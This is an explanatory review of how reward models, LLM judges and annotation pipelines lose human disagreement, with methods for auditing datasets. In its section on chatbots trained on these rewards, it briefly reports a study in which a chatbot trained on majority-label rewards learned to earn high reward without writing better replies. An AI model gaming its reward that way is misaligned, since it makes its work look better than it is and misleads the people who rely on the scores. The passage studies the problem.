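*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) combines several simple reward models, each of which always picks a winner, and uses the share of models that pick a reply to predict the share of annotators who will. On held-out prompts, a small group of these models matched annotators' vote shares better than any single model, but a single model is easy to beat because it can predict only 0 or 100 per cent. The more interesting result is that the models in each group ranked replies differently.

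*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that predict a distribution of scores, which can have several peaks. On the HelpSteer2 answers that Zhang and colleagues released, the predictions had multiple peaks more often when annotators disagreed strongly. This is desirable if people form opposing camps, because a single mean and spread can't represent them.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared majority labels with soft labels on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. Soft labels gave smaller reward gaps, as theory predicts, but their effect on benchmark scores was mixed. When models were trained on MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9 against 71.7 per cent) but lower accuracy on PPE-P, a benchmark of people's preferences (57.1 against 59.3 per cent). Majority labels also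 gave a higher average squared error in the model's probabilities on PPE-P (0.295 against 0.236).

Fang and colleagues also identify a weakness in models that predict a mean and a spread. If every mean and every standard deviation is ten times larger, the predicted winners and their probabilities stay exactly the same, so comparisons alone can't fix the size of the spread. (Zhang and colleagues' model largely avoids this, because its boundaries for ties and slight preferences set a scale.) Their solution adds two labels per reply, recording whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, then

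s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

which gives the standard deviation s, and the mean follows from either threshold.

This improved accuracy in most of their tests. But the added labels came from another reward model or a language model, which gave each reply a single score, and a single score doesn't show how people differ. The estimated spread may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty about quality more than disagreement among annotators.

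*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader test, with 25 annotators per item. Its prompts were open-ended and had many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. Reward models and language-model judges tracked human ratings less well when replies were similar in overall quality but individuals disagreed about them. Some decline is to be expected, because small differences in average ratings are harder to detect. Still, the result suggests that the problem was not limited to the reward models of 2024.

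### Chatbots trained on these rewards

Even if a reward model doesn't reflect disagreement among annotators, the chatbot trained with it may not have the same flaw, because the chatbot's own training also affects the outcome. Zhang and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained with rewards that strongly favor one response could learn to serve only one point of view. That is plausible, but they tested reward models and judges, not chatbots trained on the rewards.

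Fang and colleagues trained chatbots from a small, one-billion-parameter language model, using reward models based on MultiPref. When the reward model only picked the best of several finished replies, soft and majority labels worked about equally well. When the chatbot was trained directly on the rewards, the version using majority labels soon got worse, because it learned to earn high rewards without writing better replies. The version whose reward model predicted a mean and a spread, but had no added quality labels, also got worse, so predicting a spread did not prevent the problem on its own.

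The experiment suggests that majority labels can make a reward model easier to exploit, but it provides little evidence about minority views. Another reward model graded the chatbot's answers with a single score per reply, so serving a minority well would have raised the chatbot's score only if that model's scores happened to match the minority's preferences.

The chatbot trained on the *HelpSteer2-Preference* rewards ranked first on the Arena Hard benchmark in October 2024. But Arena Hard uses a language model to pick winners, and such judges have trouble with disputed replies too.

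### Judges that nearly always find a winner

An automated judge is a language model that rates or compares replies in place of a person. Zhang and colleagues gave one the instructions used in Arena Hard and recorded how often it named a winner instead of calling a tie.

| Kind of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
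| Disputed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disputed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The automated judge picked a winner about as often when annotators were strongly divided as when they agreed. When annotators disagreed over a reply that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant reply 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever some users would object will therefore score lower for following that policy.

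Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. They used their rating-distribution model to find the 50 most divisive prompts. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred compliance. In another six, a chatbot asked what an ambiguous request meant, and it lost in five of them. The researchers examined few prompts and chose ones where they expected trouble, so their results don't show how much the overall rankings would change.

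They recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop a judge from penalising a reasonable policy, but scoring those prompts separately would also show how chatbots behave on them.

Evaluators also usually discard some of an automated judge's uncertainty. The judge assigns a probability to each possible verdict, but they record only the most likely one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that taking the average of the distribution worked better than taking the most likely verdict in every setting they tested. If a judge gives a reply a score of 5 with a probability of 40 per cent, and scores of 2 and 1 with 30 per cent each, the most likely score is 5 but the average is 2.9. The average reflects the judge's uncertainty, which may not match disagreement among people.

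### One rating or every acceptable rating

Evaluators usually check an automated judge by comparing its ratings with gold labels from people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this comparison can lead them to select the wrong judge. Majority voting causes part of the problem, but requiring each person to choose one rating already loses information before the votes are combined.

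Suppose people must decide whether a sarcastic comment is toxic. In a forced choice, they pick "yes" or "no". If they can instead mark every reasonable answer, some will mark both. Guerdan and colleagues call the marked answers a response set. Marking both differs from answering "don't know", because someone may understand the comment and find both answers defensible.

Annotators may all find both "yes" and "no" reasonable for a comment but pick "no" when forced to choose. If one automated judge also finds both reasonable but picks "yes" when forced, and another accepts only "no", a conventional check prefers the second because it matches every forced choice, even though only the first shares the annotators' view that both answers are reasonable.

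A content filter might block a comment if at least half of people consider "toxic" a reasonable answer. Such a filter would block the comment if it used the first judge, which is correct given the people's response sets, but would let it through if it used the second.

Forced choices alone don't show annotators' response sets, meaning all the labels each person would accept. Working those out also requires β, the chance that someone who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". If 30 of 100 people pick "toxic" and β is 0, 30 per cent accept that label. If β is 0.3, another 21 people accept it, and the total of 51 per cent is enough for the filter to block the comment.

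The early version of the study tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity in online comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most often with the majority labels and was the best choice for the filter when β was 0. When β was 0.3, Mistral Small was best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same filtering decisions as people 34.5 per cent less often, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 34 per cent.

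The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports a largest loss of 31 per cent. Both figures are worst cases. On some tasks, such as one using SNLI, the best judge could still be found with the usual check.

The main weakness is that Guerdan and colleagues had only forced choices from people, so they simulated the response sets with different values of β. They estimated β for the judge models by asking them both kinds of question, and the estimates ranged from 0.04 to 0.44 on toxicity. The two models closest to the human ratings both had values above 0.3, which they take as a sign that such values are plausible for people. This evidence is rather indirect, and the size of the loss depends on β.

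In simulation, adding both kinds of rating for only 100 items allowed the researchers to choose judges almost as well as if they had known β exactly. They also suggest a clearly defined "maybe" or tie option, so that people who find both answers reasonable can say so. Where only forced choices exist, they recommend comparing the judge's answers with the full distribution of human answers instead of one gold label.

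Their correction uses one β for all items in a task and assumes that everyone who makes the same forced choice is equally likely to accept the other answer. That assumption may well be wrong for contested comments. Among people who picked "not toxic", members of the group that a comment mocks might accept "toxic" far more often than others, and an average β would hide the difference.

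## Auditing a dataset for lost disagreement and missing answers

Researchers can compare an automated judge with the full distribution of human answers only if the dataset still contains those answers. Readers often can't tell from the published description whether it does, or how many answers the project removed before release.

### What published datasets report

Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read each paper and fill in 26 categories per task. Researchers released their annotation guidelines for 34.1 per cent of tasks, reported training annotators for 18.7 per cent, and named no measure of agreement for 60 per cent.

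| How the project settled disagreements | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No method recorded | 2,030 | 76.1% |
| Majority vote | 336 | 12.6% |
| Discussion until annotators agreed | 128 | 4.8% |
| An expert or a third annotator decided | 91 | 3.4% |
| Weighted votes, other or mixed methods | 68 | 2.5% |
| Soft labels | 14 | 0.5% |

The top row also includes tasks with one annotator per item and tasks where the project averaged the answers, so it overstates how often papers don't explain how they combined labels. Among the 637 tasks with a recorded method, 53 per cent used majority vote and 2 per cent kept soft labels. These figures are approximate, because agreement between two people reading the same papers was only 0.52 (alpha) on this category. The audit has no category for skipped items, so it can't show how often papers mention them.

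Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) avoid part of the problem with the top row in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, an older review for which they coded papers by hand. They looked only at datasets for which combining labels made sense. Of these, 34 per cent used majority vote, and 46 per cent did not clearly report any method.

Hate-speech datasets have similar gaps. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 of them in 36 languages. To settle disagreements, dataset creators used majority vote in 48 datasets, brought in people from outside the original group of annotators in 27, held meetings in 8, and discarded the disputed items in 9. For more than half of the datasets (78), they reported nothing about who the annotators were.

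Reporting of missing answers is worse still, at least in the one field with a recent count. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (Eicher and da Silva, 2026) reviewed 421 studies that apply language processing to students' written comments on teaching. Only 22 (5.2 per cent) discussed non-response bias, and only 25 gave enough information to calculate the share of students who responded to the evaluation. Fifteen studies used public review sites, where a response rate has no clear meaning. Ninety explained how they treated missing data, and 68 of those deleted at least some incomplete records. Students who fill in an evaluation often leave the comment box empty, so a study needs two response rates, one for the form and one for the comments.

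Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, review 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and make the broadest case against current practice. They argue that majority voting silences minorities and that projects can raise their agreement scores by removing people who dissent. The invented grid showed that they are right about agreement scores. Their claim that consensus typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective is harder to support as a general rule, because measured differences between groups have often been small or inconsistent. The review sorts papers by theme and does not estimate how often minorities lose out, or by how much, but an auditor can estimate both for a particular dataset.

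### Accounting for every item and answer

The audit starts by counting the items and answers at each stage between collection and release. For example, a project that sent 10,000 comments to five annotators each would start with 50,000 requested answers.

| Stage | Comments | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 10,000 | 50,000 requested |
| After skips | 10,000 | 47,500 |
| After removing annotators who failed quality control | 10,000 | 43,500 |
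| After dropping comments without a majority | 9,200 | 40,100 |
| In the released file | 9,050 | 39,400 |

If the documentation explains every loss except the last, the auditor has to ask what happened to the 150 comments and 700 answers. The auditor also needs to know why each empty cell is empty.

These counts limit how far the label shares in the released data can be from those in the full dataset. If 20 per cent of the released comments are labelled "offensive", the share among all 10,000 must lie between 18.1 and 27.6 per cent, depending on the labels the 950 unreleased comments would have received.

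Outsiders often can't work out how many answers are missing from a dataset. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, papers omitted the number of annotators per item for 35 per cent of tasks, so readers could not calculate how many answers to expect. Even complete counts leave out anything that happened before counting began, such as annotators reading the task description and leaving.

### Rebuilding the labels under other rules

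If the file includes each annotator's labels, the auditor can combine them in other ways and count how many of the combined labels change. Suppose 1,000 comments each have five answers.

| Votes for "offensive" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 560 | 160 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 |

Majority vote labels 190 comments offensive, or 19 per cent. Some hate-speech datasets use a different threshold. If two votes were enough, 90 labels would change and the share would rise to 28 per cent. Requiring four matching answers would remove 160 comments, and 14 per cent of the rest would be labelled offensive. Soft labels would average 22 per cent offensive, and 370 of them would include at least one dissenting vote.

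The auditor should also break these changes down by subject, because 90 changes that all concern one religion matter more than 90 spread evenly over 1,000 comments.

An audit of a quality filter needs to compare its effect with that of removing annotators at random. Suppose that restoring the answers of 40 excluded annotators changes 300 labels. An auditor can repeatedly remove another 40 annotators at random to estimate how many labels change just because the panel is different. If random removals change about 280 labels, the filter had little effect beyond that of removing any 40 annotators. If they change about 100, the excluded annotators probably had something in common, which could be an opinion or a mistake.

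These counts measure how much depends on the rule, but they can't establish which rule is right. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes several causes of poor or conflicting labels that need different remedies. An annotator may ignore the instructions, the instructions may be unclear, the item may lack the necessary information, or the answer may depend on personal values. Few projects ask annotators to label the same items again, which would help separate random error from settled opinion. The paper cites a search of more than 80,000 language-processing papers that found only 56 reporting such a check. One of the ten researchers interviewed for the paper had apparently never heard of anyone doing it.

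### Comparing groups with a permutation test

Prabhakaran and colleagues used analysis of variance to compare how well groups of annotators agreed with the majority. A permutation test asks the same question without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution:

1. For each annotator, recalculate the combined label on their items without their own answer, and measure how well they agree with it.
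2. Calculate the difference between the groups' average scores.
3. Shuffle the group names among the annotators, keeping each annotator's answers together, and calculate the difference again.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three older annotators have kappas of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and five younger ones have 0.38, 0.45, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55. The averages differ by 0.13. There are only 56 ways to choose which three of the eight count as "older", so we can check them all. Three of them give a difference of at least 0.13 in either direction, so the p-value is 3/56, or 0.054.

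The auditor should shuffle annotators rather than individual answers. Otherwise the test would treat 200 answers from one harsh annotator as if they came from 200 people, and would underestimate how large a difference chance can produce. If the groups received different kinds of comments, the auditor should shuffle only among annotators who labeled comparable comments.

The test can include the small groups that analysts often drop, although it will detect only large differences for them. Munir and colleagues cite work in which 42 per cent of experiments excluded minorities during preprocessing because their categories had too few members.

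An average can still hide a real difference. If a group disagrees with the other annotators only on jokes about an accent, and those jokes are 1 per cent of the file, its overall kappa will barely change. Opposite patterns within a group can also cancel out, as they did for older liberals and older conservatives in *Who and What?*. The auditor can repeat the test for each sensitive subject, but with many tests, some differences will appear by chance.

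### Modelling which answers are missing

To study skips, the auditor first sets aside every cell for which the project never requested an answer. For the remaining cells, a logistic model can estimate the chance that annotator i skips item j:

log(P(skip) / (1 − P(skip))) = a + b·x_j + c·z_i + u_i.

Here, x_j contains the item's features, such as its length, its subject or how much the other annotators disagreed about it, and z_i contains the annotator's recorded features, such as age or experience. The term u_i allows some annotators to skip more than others for unrecorded reasons. Leaving out u_i could be misleading, because one person may account for a large part of the skips, as one annotator did for the financial complaints.

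If b is 1.1 for graphic content, the odds of a skip are three times as high for graphic comments as for others. An annotator who skips 3 per cent of mild comments would then skip about 8.5 per cent of graphic ones. This difference would rule out MCAR and show the auditor which comments may need extra weight or more answers. But the auditor can't use the model to tell whether the data are MAR or MNAR, because it can't include the answer the annotator would have given.

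### What Little's test can rule out

A test published by the statistician Roderick Little in 1988 gives a single verdict on MCAR. It sorts the rows of a table by which values are missing and, as *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) explains, checks whether the averages of the observed values are similar across these patterns. Under MCAR they should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

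d² = Σ n_s (ȳ_s − μ̂_s)ᵀ Σ̂_s⁻¹ (ȳ_s − μ̂_s), summed over the patterns s,

where n_s is the number of rows with pattern s and ȳ_s holds the averages of the values observed in those rows. The expected averages μ̂_s and covariances Σ̂_s come from a model fitted to the whole table.

Suppose that one annotator receives 1,000 comments, rates 900 and skips 100. Software has already given every comment a toxicity score. The average score is 0.40 for the rated comments and 0.50 for the skipped ones, with a standard deviation of 0.20. With gaps in only one column, the formula reduces to

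d² = (0.50 − 0.40)² × (900 × 100 / 1,000) / 0.20² = 22.5.

Under MCAR, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so the test firmly rejects MCAR.

The annotator's own ratings no longer affect the calculation, so the result would be 22.5 whether the annotator found all the skipped comments offensive or none of them. Rejecting MCAR therefore leaves both MAR and MNAR possible, as *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to checking medical data for AI, also warns.

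Passing the test doesn't rule out MNAR either. If the annotator skips comments that offend them, and what offends them is unrelated to the toxicity score, the skipped and rated comments will have similar average scores. The data will then usually pass the test, even though the missing answers depend on the annotator's opinion. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows that data with gaps in several variables can sometimes refute a stricter form of MAR, but can never confirm it.

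Little's test is also poorly suited to annotation data. It assumes that values are normally distributed, but ratings of 0, 1 or 2 are not. And when each item goes to a different small group of annotators, nearly every row has its own pattern of gaps, and most of the gaps come from how the project assigned the work.

*Testing MCAR via covariances* (Aleksić, 2025) proposes an alternative to Little's test that checks whether gaps in one column are related to the values in another. With two annotators, it would check whether Ben tends to skip the comments that Ada rates as offensive. In simulations, it detected departures from MCAR more often than Little's test did. But it can't check whether Ben's gaps depend on the ratings he would have given, because those ratings are missing.

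### Asking again about skipped items

Only new answers can show what the missing ones would have been. An annotation project can follow the random-song study of LaunchCast listeners by drawing a random sample of its skipped requests and asking the same annotators to answer them.

Suppose that a project with 10,000 requests has the same figures as the earlier example: 26 per cent skipped, 27 per cent of the answers "offensive", and a true share anywhere from 20 to 46 per cent. The project follows up 200 randomly chosen skips, everyone replies, and 77 per cent of the replies are "offensive". The estimate for all requests is

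0.74 × 0.27 + 0.26 × 0.77 = 0.40,

with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points if the answers are independent. Two hundred answers reduce a range of 26 points to one of less than four.

If a quarter of the 200 skip again, about 6.5 per cent of all requests remain unexplained, which leaves a range 6.5 points wide before accounting for sampling error.

To test for MNAR, the auditor compares the follow-up answers with the original answers that similar annotators gave to similar items. If the two sets of answers clearly differ, the recorded features do not explain the skips. However, people may also answer differently because time has passed. The auditor can measure this drift by including some items that the annotators have already answered, which also makes the batch look less like a list of items they avoided.

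### When only combined labels are available

Many datasets contain one label per item and nothing else. The auditor can then give a random sample of items to new annotators and see how often their majority differs from the released label. The sample size for a 95 per cent confidence interval is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²,

where p is the expected share of changed labels and h is the margin of error. If the auditor expects about 25 per cent of labels to change and wants to know the figure to within 5 points, then

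n = 3.84 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05² ≈ 289 items.

With five annotators per item, that means 1,445 answers. A margin of 3 points would need 801 items and 4,005 answers.

The same formula applies to plain labelling errors. For an error rate of 5 per cent, Klie and colleagues calculate that checking 456 items gives a margin of about 2 percentage points, and they recommend checking at least 500. The median sample in the papers they reviewed was 200, which gives a margin of about 3 points, so the true rate behind an estimate of 5 per cent could be anywhere from 2 to 8 per cent.

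A random sample may contain too few items with a rare label. If 10 per cent of the released labels are "offensive", a sample of 289 items will include only about 29 with that label, and the margin of error for it will be roughly 16 points. The auditor can draw a separate sample for each label and weight the results by how common each label is.

A panel of new annotators can also miss disagreement if it is too small. If 30 per cent of people hold a minority view on each item, a random panel of five will be unanimous on about 17 per cent of the items. If only 10 per cent hold the minority view, the panel needs 29 people for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

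Close votes often come out differently with a new panel, so a changed label does not prove that the old one was wrong. Giving the same items to two new panels shows how often labels differ by chance. If the panels disagree with each other on 10 per cent of items but each disagrees with the released labels on 25 per cent, chance can't explain all of the second figure. The original project may have used different instructions or recruited different people.

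A large sample doesn't help if the people checking it overlook errors. Klie and colleagues argue for larger samples using TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, organisations and places. The dataset's creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7 per cent, but a later team that inspected every item found 23.9 per cent. For a random sample of 300, an estimate of 6.7 per cent has a confidence interval of roughly 4 to 10 per cent, so sample size can't explain the difference. The later team probably rejected labels that the creators had accepted.

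The new annotators should be independent of the original project and should not see the released labels. Munir and colleagues report that people who review a plausible machine-made label are more likely to confirm it than to make the effort to disagree, and a label marked "gold" could well have the same effect.

Re-annotation can't recover items that the project dropped before release. A dataset with every contested comment removed will look excellent, since the new annotators will mostly agree about what is left. If the source of the texts is still available, the auditor can collect a new sample the same way the project did and have the same panels label both sets. Much more disagreement on the new texts would suggest that the project had removed difficult ones, although the source may have changed.

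### People who never became annotators

All of these tests use data only from people who took part. If a project recruited no speakers of a dialect, the dataset will contain none of their disagreements or skipped answers. Munir and colleagues argue that some supposedly hard-to-reach groups are absent because of how annotation platforms work. They cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while most annotation tools are designed for desktop computers.

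If the project recorded who the annotators were, the auditor can compare them with the people the model will serve. Leaving out a group that makes up 5 per cent of users can shift the average vote share by at most 5 percentage points, but on comments about that group, its members' answers may be the ones the project needs most. If nobody from the group took part, weighting can't supply those answers, and the project can only get them by recruiting some members.

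People who did take part may also have given answers they did not believe. Munir and colleagues describe annotators who guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. Their labels would agree with each other and stay the same if they answered again, so the tests above would not detect the problem. Confidential interviews might reveal it, especially if the interviewer has no say over anyone's pay.

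### Publishing annotators' answers

Publishing annotator-level labels with details about each person makes most of the audit easier, but it can expose the annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce an extract from a 2023 paper on online attacks as an example of thorough reporting. Its 14 annotators included one who identified as Javanese, one as Minang and one as being from Flores. If a project attached such details to annotator-level labels, a colleague could easily work out who had given which answers. On questions about religion or politics, those answers might be more sensitive than the details themselves.

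Replacing annotators' names with random codes reduces the privacy risk, and the auditor can still rebuild the labels and study which answers were skipped. But a code still links all of one person's answers, so someone who knows a few of them could find the rest. Removing the codes too makes it impossible to compare annotators, which is a limitation of HelpSteer2.

Merging small groups into larger ones also protects privacy, but it hides the minorities the audit is supposed to find. For small groups, the project may do better to run the permutation test itself and publish only the result, or to let an outside auditor use the full records under a confidentiality agreement. Even published results can identify someone if a group has only one or two members.

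Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that demands for better reporting should not push researchers to collect sensitive details that are unnecessary or unsafe. Before annotation begins, projects also need to ask annotators for consent to publish a record of their opinions, because someone who agreed to rate comments for a content filter did not necessarily agree to that.
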